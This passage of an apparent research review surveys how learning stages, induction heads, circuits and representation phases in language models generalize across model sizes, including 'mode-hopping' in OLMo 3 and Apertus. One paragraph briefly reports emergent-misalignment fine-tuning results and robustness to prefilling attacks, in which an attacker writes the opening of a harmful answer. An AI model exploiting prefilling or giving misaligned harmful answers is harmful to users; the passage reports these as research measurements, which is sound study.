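The small runs also gave no way to predict which OLMo 2 models would reach the final stage. A small model with 0.01% task data resembles OLMo 2 7B, and one with 0.1% resembles OLMo 2 32B, but the small experiments don't show which percentage corresponds to which model size.

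### Testing the cause at larger sizes

The OLMo 2 results don't show that uneven name frequencies cause the early stage in large models, because all four models trained on text with naturally uneven frequencies and there is no balanced run to compare them with. The explanation is plausible, though, since Michaelov and colleagues found that models of many sizes first learn the frequencies of individual words.

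*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to test such claims on a public run. Researchers start from a saved checkpoint and its optimizer state, change the batches of data that come next, and repeat the training from there. To test the frequency stage, they would need to train from the beginning, but only for nine billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the main pretraining phase of OLMo 2 32B. Testing the switch to the correct strategy would take hundreds of billions of tokens.

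Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, ran a related experiment on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They inserted invented tasks into ordinary pretraining text at controlled rates, from about a thousand per batch to one example every ten batches. In one task, the model had to learn an arbitrary order over 100 tokens and use it to compare two of them.

Models learned frequent tasks before rare ones, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition for capacity. Their longest runs covered 210 billion tokens, so the experiment extends to about 2,500 times the compute of Chan and colleagues' small models. It shows that a task's frequency affects whether and when models of these sizes learn it, but it did not test whether a model relies first on name frequency and then on position.

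Small experiments can also produce an order that pretraining does not. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started from released checkpoints rather than from small experiments. Its prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. Each prompt includes an example in which "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

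The researchers blocked the model's access to different parts of the prompt to see which parts most influenced its answer. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" became more influential than the closest example in OLMo 2 7B, but accuracy did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo 3 7B and the Comma model clearly showed the same order. But when Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, the two changes happened together, or accuracy rose first. Concentrated training on a task can therefore change a sequence that develops slowly in pretraining, much as 1% task data removed the position stage in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

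### Plateaus and thresholds in learning facts

Two earlier experiments with invented biographies also found distinct stages or thresholds, but the checks at larger sizes were weaker.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on descriptions of fictional people that gave details such as birthplace, university and employer. The model quickly learned how common each answer was. Its loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. If there are 200 equally likely universities, for example, that level is ln 200, or about 5.3. The model began to learn which person had attended which university only after the plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

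To find out what changed during the plateau, the researchers trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of a partly trained one. These patterns determine which earlier words the model uses at each point. Patterns from late in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. The original model had evidently been learning which earlier words to use to find the relevant name, even though its score was not improving.

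In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Chan and colleagues report the opposite when they cite this result. The actual result seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' own finding that balanced data speeds up learning, but the two may be compatible, because uneven data also slowed learning about rare people after the plateau, and comparing countries requires knowledge of the rare ones.

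Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three stages at 163 and 400 million parameters and concluded that the length of the plateau depends more on the data than on model size. They did not check their results against a large public run, and they present the extension to natural text as speculation.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on similar biographies mixed with web text. With the mixture held fixed, models below a critical size memorized almost nothing, while models somewhat above it recalled more than 60% of the facts. For a given model size, recall also rose sharply above a critical share of biographies in the data. A 70-million-parameter model recalled 0.8% of the facts at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, and 58.1% at 45%.

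Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. This somewhat supports Chan and colleagues' view that OLMo 2 7B lacked capacity.

Gu and colleagues derived a rule for how common a fact must be for a model to learn it. This minimum frequency should fall as a power of model size, and they measured an exponent of about −1.15 in their small models. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer.

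They again found a critical share in larger Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only 2 and 1 billion tokens of the mixture, respectively, with far fewer biographies. This training took about half the compute of their standard 410-million-parameter run, so it extends the result to larger models but not to longer training. They also tested finished Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on real facts, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models again recalled rarer facts, and the relation between size and rarity roughly followed a power law whose slope varied between model families. This supports the link between size and rarity, but testing finished models can't reveal when they learned the facts.

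### Rare facts as a substitute for early checkpoints

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, extended a small controlled experiment to frontier models, which have no public checkpoints. They first trained eight existing open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts. The models consistently learned to verify a fact ("Is Paris the capital of France?") before they could produce it ("What is the capital of France?").

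To test frontier models, the researchers used a fact's web coverage as a stand-in for training time. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about share-index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. If the small experiment carries over, a model should fail to verify or produce the most obscure facts, verify but not produce somewhat better-known ones, and do both with the best-known. The results broadly followed this pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

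This is evidence about frontier models, but it doesn't establish the order in which they learned anything. A finished model that can verify a fact without producing it may not have learned to produce it yet, or may have learned and then forgotten. Forgetting is a real possibility because, in Davidson and colleagues' experiments, further training on unrelated facts damaged models' ability to produce facts much more than their ability to verify them. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by testing both abilities at successive checkpoints of a frontier run.

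## Attention heads, circuits and the shape of representations

Test scores can't always show whether two models that learn the same skills in the same order also use the same mechanisms. If the mechanisms differ, the models could fail on different unusual inputs, and the large model might have no equivalent of the component that a monitoring tool for the small model was built around. A claim about internal development can concern the order in which components form, when they form, or what they do, and evidence for one kind of claim is not evidence for the others.

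### How an induction head works

A transformer has several attention heads in each of its layers, and the best-studied kind is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the model completes the pattern in two steps (treating each word as one token):

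1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" therefore carries a record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, looks for positions with a record of the current token, "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and makes that word more probable as the next one.

An induction head differs from an n-gram table because it works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. It needs the output of a head in an earlier layer to do this, so an ordinary model with only one layer can't form an induction head.

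### One transition from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, with one run of each. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage.

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Individual predictions changed as expected from induction heads. Models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name was repeated, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after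 "Mrs".

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is weaker for larger models. The simplest models had only attention layers, without the MLP layers that ordinary transformers also have.

| | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 to 6 layers | 1 to 6 layers | 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Checkpoints | 200, every 50 steps | 200, every 50 steps | 14 or 15, mostly at doubling step counts |
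| Effect of disabling induction heads | Removes almost all in-context learning | Reduces in-context learning | Not tested |
| The researchers' rating of the evidence that these heads do most of the work | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

With small models, they could also intervene in training by changing the architecture so that a single layer could carry out both steps. One-layer models then went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. For the full-scale models, they could only observe that the two changes happened together.

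Even the timing is known only roughly. The full-scale models have a checkpoint at about 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, or later for the two largest, whose batches had grown by then. At most one checkpoint therefore falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so one model could have made the transition at 2.5 billion and another at 4 billion without the difference showing. The small models, which had far more frequent checkpoints, made the transition at about 1 to 3 billion.

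Xia and colleagues saw no such transition in the OPT models, but they could easily have missed an early one at any size. Checkpoints for models with 13 billion or more parameters start at 8 billion tokens, when the transition should already be over. Those for smaller models start earlier but are more than 8 billion tokens apart on average. They also measured perplexity and task accuracy, not how much predictions improve over the course of a passage.

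Olsson and colleagues warn that other mechanisms may form in large models during the same window, because any mechanism that combines heads from different layers could become possible then. They found some evidence of this. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence, and another sorted short phrases into categories. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that found the earlier occurrence of a token but then made a repeat less likely, which a study of only the smaller models would have missed.

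### Heads that take over later

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by a difference in loss, which can't show what happens after the transition. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. But "in-context learning" more often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and models of different sizes may do this in different ways.

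*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads. If a prompt contains pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", a function-vector head produces a compact representation of the task, something like "give the opposite". Adding this representation to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

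The researchers tested 12 fully trained models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. They disabled up to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. The two types of head are mostly separate but behave somewhat alike, so when the researchers disabled one type, they left the strongest heads of the other intact.

In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then affected accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, whereas disabling function-vector heads clearly reduced it. The gap between the two types widened with model size. At 70 million parameters their effects were similar, so anyone who studied only that model would have overestimated how much induction heads contribute in larger ones.

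This doesn't overturn the earlier result. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between early and late tokens in models above 345 million parameters, although this advantage shrank as models got larger. Much of the disagreement came from using the same name for two different abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads formed considerably earlier in training than function-vector heads, and that some induction heads later became function-vector heads, but never the reverse. The evidence for this order stops at Pythia-6.9B, their largest model with public checkpoints. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Biderman and colleagues instead interpret the result as models relying less on induction heads as they memorize each task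 in their weights. Neither explanation rules out a much larger model skipping the induction stage.

### Circuits across the Pythia models

Most tasks need several components working together. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can do a given task nearly as well as the whole model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every checkpoint. In larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they tested only behaviour.

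The researchers chose four simple tasks: picking the right pronoun for a name, making a verb agree with its subject, giving a war an end date later than its start date, and identifying the recipient in a sentence. In the last task, a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all others carried signals from an altered sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

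Only the recipient task received a full analysis of the algorithm. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to direct attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

Once this algorithm had formed, it remained stable for the rest of training in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The expected heads usually accounted for more than half of the measured effect at each step of the algorithm, and for more than 70% at the last step. The main difference between sizes was that the 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads.

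The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function just as another took it up. Performance barely changed, because other heads compensated. Larger models used more components and generally kept the same ones for longer. Biderman and colleagues conclude that claims about what a particular neuron does are too specific for a general theory, which should describe mechanisms in terms that hold across models.

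The attention heads formed after similar numbers of training tokens in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, shortly before or at the same time as the ability they support. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the recipient task, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than those between 410 million and 2.8 billion. This fits poorly with the idea that models of different sizes learn an ability at the same loss, which predicts that the larger models would need fewer tokens. Each size was trained only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

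Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one model family and chose tasks that small models could learn. A harder task might allow several algorithms, and a large model could learn one that a small model can't implement. The largest model whose circuits they examined took about 5 × 10²¹ operations to train, by the usual rule, which is more than four orders of magnitude below 10²⁶.

### Which properties should carry over

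The Pythia circuits kept their algorithm while the heads changed, so whether two models have "the same" circuit depends on what we compare. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Functional:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they form at similar points in training.
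- **Positional:** they occupy similar layers, counted either from the bottom or as a fraction of the model's depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, as the two heads in an induction circuit do.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activations.

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The others are additional claims, and each needs its own evidence.

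To test two of them, Trott studied one-back heads, which direct much of their attention to the immediately preceding token. A head of this kind performs the first step of an induction circuit. The test covered Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds at each size. For each head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

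R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to its predecessor.

The strongest one-back head emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The curves for larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds at the same model size and at 0.95 between sizes, although their shared shape accounts for some of the correlation.

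The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, one-back heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. The study therefore supports developmental correspondence up to 410 million parameters, but only limited positional correspondence. It measured where the heads direct their attention and did not test whether they do the same job.

Trott also suggests that mechanisms are likely to generalize if they work directly on sequences of tokens and have an obvious use in predicting the next one. It also helps if more abstract versions of the same operation are possible. One-back and induction heads meet these criteria. Frontier models also learn by predicting tokens, so they probably form such heads early in training. The criteria are much less helpful for multi-step arithmetic, where it isn't obvious which mechanism would be useful.

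Predicting when a frontier model would form these heads is harder. Every Pythia model processes 2.1 million tokens per step, so the Pythia results can't show whether the number of tokens or the number of steps determines the timing. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained processed about 1 million tokens per step and made their transition after 1 to 3 billion tokens, or 1,000 to 3,000 steps. The Pythia figure of 2 billion tokens, or 1,000 steps, fits both ranges. Larger runs tend to use larger batches, and OLMo 2 32B had processed about 9 billion tokens near step 1,000. If the number of steps determines the timing, one-back heads would form after several times as many tokens in that model as in Pythia.

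### Expansion and compression

Some researchers measure all of a model's representations together, which lets them compare models without matching individual heads. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, estimated how much these numbers reveal about the text before a given point and about the text that follows it. They call the first quantity complexity and the second expressivity. A model that kept only the information useful for prediction would have a ratio close to 1:

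optimality = expressivity / complexity = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

Here X is the input, Y is the text to predict, Z is the representation, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

An older theory of neural networks predicts that representations first expand, gaining information about the output, and then compress, losing information about the input that doesn't help with prediction. Researchers have disputed how general the compression phase is, even in simple networks. Conklin and colleagues found both phases in OLMo 2 7B and 32B. In the 7-billion-parameter model, compression began as the loss started to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model's representations expanded normally, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum.

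The paper concludes that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. Its results for other model families complicate this conclusion, especially when we compare how much text each model was trained on relative to its size.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | After the initial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 43 | Still expanding late in training |
| OLMo 2 32B | About 190 | Compresses |
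| Pythia-1.4B | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 570 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 1B | About 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | About 6,500 | Some compression, but stays away from the optimum |

Two smaller SmolLM2 models, with roughly 100 and 400 million parameters, hardly compressed, though their first checkpoints come late enough to have missed part of the process. In the table, models with very few tokens per parameter have not begun to compress, and those with very many compress poorly. Conklin and colleagues similarly suggest that Pythia-6.9B was undertrained and that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data. The token-to-parameter ratio can't fully explain the pattern, because OLMo 2 1B passed through the middle of this range early in training without settling into compression, possibly in part because its learning rate was still high.

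The comparison covers the order of the two phases in models up to OLMo 2 32B. It suggests that a large model trained for long enough will go through both, but a frontier model trained on relatively little text for its size could finish before the expansion phase ends. Conklin and colleagues also found that finished models from several families end up close to the optimum, though they may have taken different paths there.

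In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured roughly how many independent directions a model's representations use. They report the same sequence of three phases in OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion. The number of directions first falls rapidly, then grows substantially at about the time when the models are best at reproducing short word sequences from their training data.

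That range of Pythia sizes includes the 6.9-billion-parameter model that Conklin and colleagues found still expanding late in training. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the number of directions in use and the amount of information about the input can change separately. But "expansion" may refer to different events in the two studies.

Li and colleagues show that such phases can arise when some tokens are much more common than others and the representations have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Both conditions hold in language models generally, which is a reason to expect similar phases in larger ones. Post-training on example answers and on preferences between answers produced another expansion of the representations. The models improved on material like the new training data but became less robust on other material.

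Researchers also study representations with probes, simple classifiers like those van der Wal and colleagues used. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The probes could detect morally loaded words from about step 1,000, positive or negative sentiment from step 2,000, moral meaning that depends on a combination of words from step 5,000, and grammatical errors from step 6,000.

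This seems to reverse the order found in behavioural tests, where grammar comes before meaning, probably because a sentence's sentiment can be identified from a single word such as "terrible", while detecting an error in word order requires comparing several words. The order of these onsets was tested only at 1 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson also examined OLMo 3 7B, but its 20 checkpoints are spread over 1.4 million steps, too far apart to show the order of events in the first 6,000 steps.

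A model does not always use the information that a probe can read from it. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split the activations of seven small models into components and looked for sets that preserved either the activations or the model's predictions. Preserving the activations took a median of 73% of the components, while preserving the predictions took only 6.6%. The smaller sets lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and produced activations that bore little resemblance to the originals. A phase in the overall geometry could therefore consist mostly of changes that hardly affect the model's predictions.

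## Behaviour that switches back and forth in runs of 32 and 70 billion parameters

An emergence time is weak evidence of the order of learning if the model passes a test at one checkpoint and fails it at the next. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that this happens repeatedly in large open runs. OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus at 8 and 70 billion kept switching between a strategy that generalizes and a shallow one, which the researchers call mode-hopping. The switching was not visible in the loss or in standard benchmark scores.

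### Tests with a tempting wrong answer

On most tests, a model that has learned the task and a model that relies on a shortcut give the same answer. Wen and colleagues designed tests on which the two models give different answers. One prompt contains solved sums whose answers count upwards: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3. The model must then complete 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the count gives 4. The full version has 32 solved sums, so continuing the count gives 33, and there are 494 test questions.

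The other five tests follow the same principle.

| Test | Example | Shallow answer | Answer that generalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews in which the prompt labels praise "negative" and criticism "positive" | The usual label | The flipped label |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that doesn't | 83 | The solution to the last problem |
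| Plausibility | Obviously true or false claims, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
| Intuition | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then further questions | None fixed | Answers that fit that person |

Except on the persona test, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers instead of grading generated text, so a badly formatted answer could not count as a failure. They averaged each result over four random seeds. They also used only checkpoints from the main pretraining stage, in which the data came in random order, so a scheduled change of data can't explain the results.

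### From 81% to 0% and back

On the counting test, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The persona test produced similar swings. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the model could name Hitler from the list of facts roughly 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The persona test has only five questions per person, so changed answers to a few of them could produce the whole swing, which makes it much weaker evidence than the counting test.

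Wen and colleagues also found hops after fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrow task. In one experiment, they trained checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, then asked what the function does. In another, they gave the checkpoints distances from an unnamed city to known ones and asked which city it was. Success on both tasks rose and fell depending on which checkpoint they used.

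A third experiment tested emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same training made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less so. A weak effect combined with noise could also produce this pattern, so the result is less convincing than the counting test.

Differences between checkpoints can survive longer post-training. The researchers picked two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, they scored 53% and 21% for robustness to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the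 model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one. These results make it harder to dismiss the switching as an effect of odd prompts, but they are only suggestive, because GPQA has just a few hundred questions and the main comparison involves two checkpoints.

### How far the checks rule out other explanations

Chance in the choice of questions can't explain the drop on the counting test, because with 494 questions the standard error of an 81% score is about 2 percentage points. A general fault in the evaluation is also unlikely, because accuracy stayed stable in the same runs on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge.

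*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tested seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly at intervals of about 1,000 steps. Scores fluctuated throughout training in eight of nine task categories, and larger models were not reliably steadier. But the fluctuations were small. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter run, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the overall score and at most 2.9 points for any of the eight categories. Fluctuations of this size could push a score of 79% over an 80% threshold but could not account for a drop from 81% to zero.

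Accuracy may exaggerate a small internal change. Wen and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and this difference also switched back and forth. That makes an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring less likely, but the models could still have been closely balanced between the two strategies. All the questions in the counting test share the same tempting pattern, so a modest shift in preference could flip nearly every answer at once. Probabilities also change fastest when two answers are about equally likely. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities would better indicate how large the underlying shift was.

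To test whether the optimizer was unstable, the researchers took a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model and trained it for one more step on randomly chosen text. The answers barely changed, even at a very high learning rate. This rules out flips from one step to the next, but the answers could still drift over the roughly 2,000 steps between checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart (assuming batches about as large as OLMo 2 32B's).

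Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced mode-hopping on the counting and similar tests but did not eliminate it. Nishida and colleagues found that averaging made ordinary benchmarks steadier, so mode-hopping seems to be more than the usual fluctuation around a trend. But this check is hard to interpret, because averaging the weights does not necessarily average the behaviour when two strategies compete.

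In the most informative experiment, Wen and colleagues identified parts of the original training data that had pushed the model towards counting or towards calculating, then continued training a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on one kind or the other. Each kind made the model settle on the matching behaviour, while randomly chosen data left it switching between the two. The data in each stretch of training can therefore control the switching, at least on this test. The researchers suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity.

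Wen and colleagues have not shown that hops involve a change of mechanism. A version of their paper posted in May defined the two modes as distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits, while the September version calls them computations. Neither version traces the circuits during a hop. The researchers also used summaries of activations and gradients, including a measure of how many independent directions the representations use, to try to predict which checkpoints would generalize. Even with the best layer chosen for each measure, average correlations were only 0.35 to 0.56, and a random baseline reached 0.4.

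The model may therefore have kept both strategies throughout. Its accuracy on ordinary mathematical problems held steady, so it could almost certainly still subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens. On this reading, it no longer favoured subtraction on problems where a pattern offered an easier answer, and the order in which it learned the underlying abilities is unaffected.

### What changes with size

The smaller models often stayed with the shallow answer. Wen and colleagues report that, on IMDB film reviews with flipped labels, the smaller models' accuracy was always below 50%, while the larger models often followed the new labels. OLMo 3 7B's accuracy also stayed near 0% throughout pretraining when it had to count letters after several examples with the same answer. On two of the three intuition problems, it mostly gave the intuitive answer. OLMo 3 32B got these tests right more often, but it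 switched back and forth. On the intuition problems, it did so mainly after a lot of training.

A smaller model can look more consistent because it has not begun to use the better strategy. Wen and colleagues conclude that larger models switch back and forth on harder tasks, but two sizes per family are too few to predict which tasks would make a frontier model do so. The larger models generalized better than the smaller ones at equal numbers of tokens, but not at equal compute.

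The models seldom switched behaviour on different tests at the same time. Results on the two main sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and results on sentiment and topic tests were almost uncorrelated. Behaviour on reworded versions of the same reviews did switch together, which is further evidence that the switching isn't random noise. Correlations were higher in the larger models, so a very large model might switch strategy on many tasks at once, but no one has tested this at frontier scale.

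The evidence from Apertus-70B is less detailed than that from OLMo 3 32B. Apertus has a little over 40 released checkpoints for 15 trillion tokens, or roughly one every 350 billion. The researchers saw hops between them, but a drop and recovery within 40 billion tokens would usually fall between two checkpoints. The model in *LLM360 K2* is a similar size and has more closely spaced checkpoints, which would allow a finer test, although its run was much shorter.

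### Abilities that decline during pretraining

Researchers had already seen models get worse at some tasks as training continued. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints from 4 to 300 billion tokens, using twelve tests on which larger models were known to do worse. In one test, the model has to produce a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but a model that relies on memory answers "fonder".

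On five tests, scores clearly fell during training, and they fell faster in larger models. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, also seemed to decline on three others. In one of these, a model has to repeat a sentence without correcting its errors. The largest model had been among the best at this before its score dropped, while the smaller models' scores didn't drop. A study of only the small models would have missed this. But Pythia has one run per size, so the drop could be peculiar to that run.

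McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, found similar declines in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Frontier developers' results from checkpoints within their own runs are rarely published, but by the usual rule the largest run here took only about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about 800 times less than 10²⁶. On several tests, the larger models improved and then got worse during training. On the test of repeating errors, the 52-billion-parameter model's score fell, rose and fell again within one run.

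Scores on a logic test flipped several times at every model size. The correct answer to every question was "Yes", and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small changes could therefore have large effects on accuracy. The counting test has a similar weakness.

*LLM360* (2023) reports that over a longer run of 1.3 trillion tokens, Amber's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also seemed to fall, while its scores on two tests of science and common sense rose.

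Some of these declines may be temporary. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) compared models of different sizes and found that, on six of eleven such tests, scores fell with size but rose again in the largest models. A frontier run might go through the same fall and recovery, as the larger OPT models did when predicting some individual tokens. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on all eleven tests. The decline therefore depends partly on how a model interprets the prompt, and a falling score does not necessarily mean the model has lost the underlying skill.

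### Dating a skill that comes and goes

If a skill comes and goes, its emergence time depends on the rule for dating it. Suppose OLMo 3 32B first passed 80% on the counting test at 2.17 trillion tokens. A rule that requires three passes in a row would date the skill to 2.21 trillion at the earliest. A rule that uses the last time the score rose above 80% might date it much later. If the weak checkpoint at 4.9 trillion tokens fell below 80% and the score then recovered, the first and last rises above 80% would be at least 2.7 trillion tokens apart, about half the run.

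Sparse checkpoints can hide this switching. Someone with only the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would see a steady score of about 81%, while someone with only the one at 2.19 trillion would conclude that the model had never learned the task. Averaging the three scores gives 54%, which passes a 50% threshold but not an 80% one.

Checkpoint spacing also affects the date itself. Suppose a model starts switching back and forth, and from then on has an independent 50% chance of passing at each checkpoint. On average, it first passes at the second checkpoint but doesn't complete a run of three passes until the fourteenth.

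| Checkpoint spacing | Average wait for first pass | Average wait for three passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 40 billion | 280 billion |
| 50 billion tokens | 100 billion | 700 billion |
| 350 billion tokens | 700 billion | 4.9 trillion |

Real hops are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how two suites could give different orderings just because their developers saved checkpoints at different intervals. The stricter rule makes the difference larger. Reporting the share of checkpoints that pass within each stretch of training would be more informative than reporting a single date.

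A sample of checkpoints shows a broad trend more easily than the date of a change. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tracked a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on false-belief tests, which ask where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. The scores varied considerably across the full set of checkpoints, but 50 evenly spaced ones showed the same general trend.

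### Which orderings are at risk

Mode-hopping mainly casts doubt on the order in which competing strategies appear, such as Chan and colleagues' three stages in comparing countries. The rising accuracy of OLMo 2 32B supports the general direction, but 26 checkpoints are too few to show whether the model briefly returned to an earlier strategy. The date of its switch to the correct strategy is therefore less certain than the order of the stages. Mode-hopping could also affect Yang and colleagues' test with made-up words, because the test pits applying a rule against copying the closest example.

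Orderings based on ordinary tasks are more reliable. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the examples in the prompt demonstrate the task without deliberately suggesting a wrong answer, and requiring three passes in a row barely changed the agreement between models. The early n-gram phases and the rapid learning of grammar are more reliable still, because researchers have found them in many separate runs and with closely spaced checkpoints.

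## Theoretical reasons for and against a stable order

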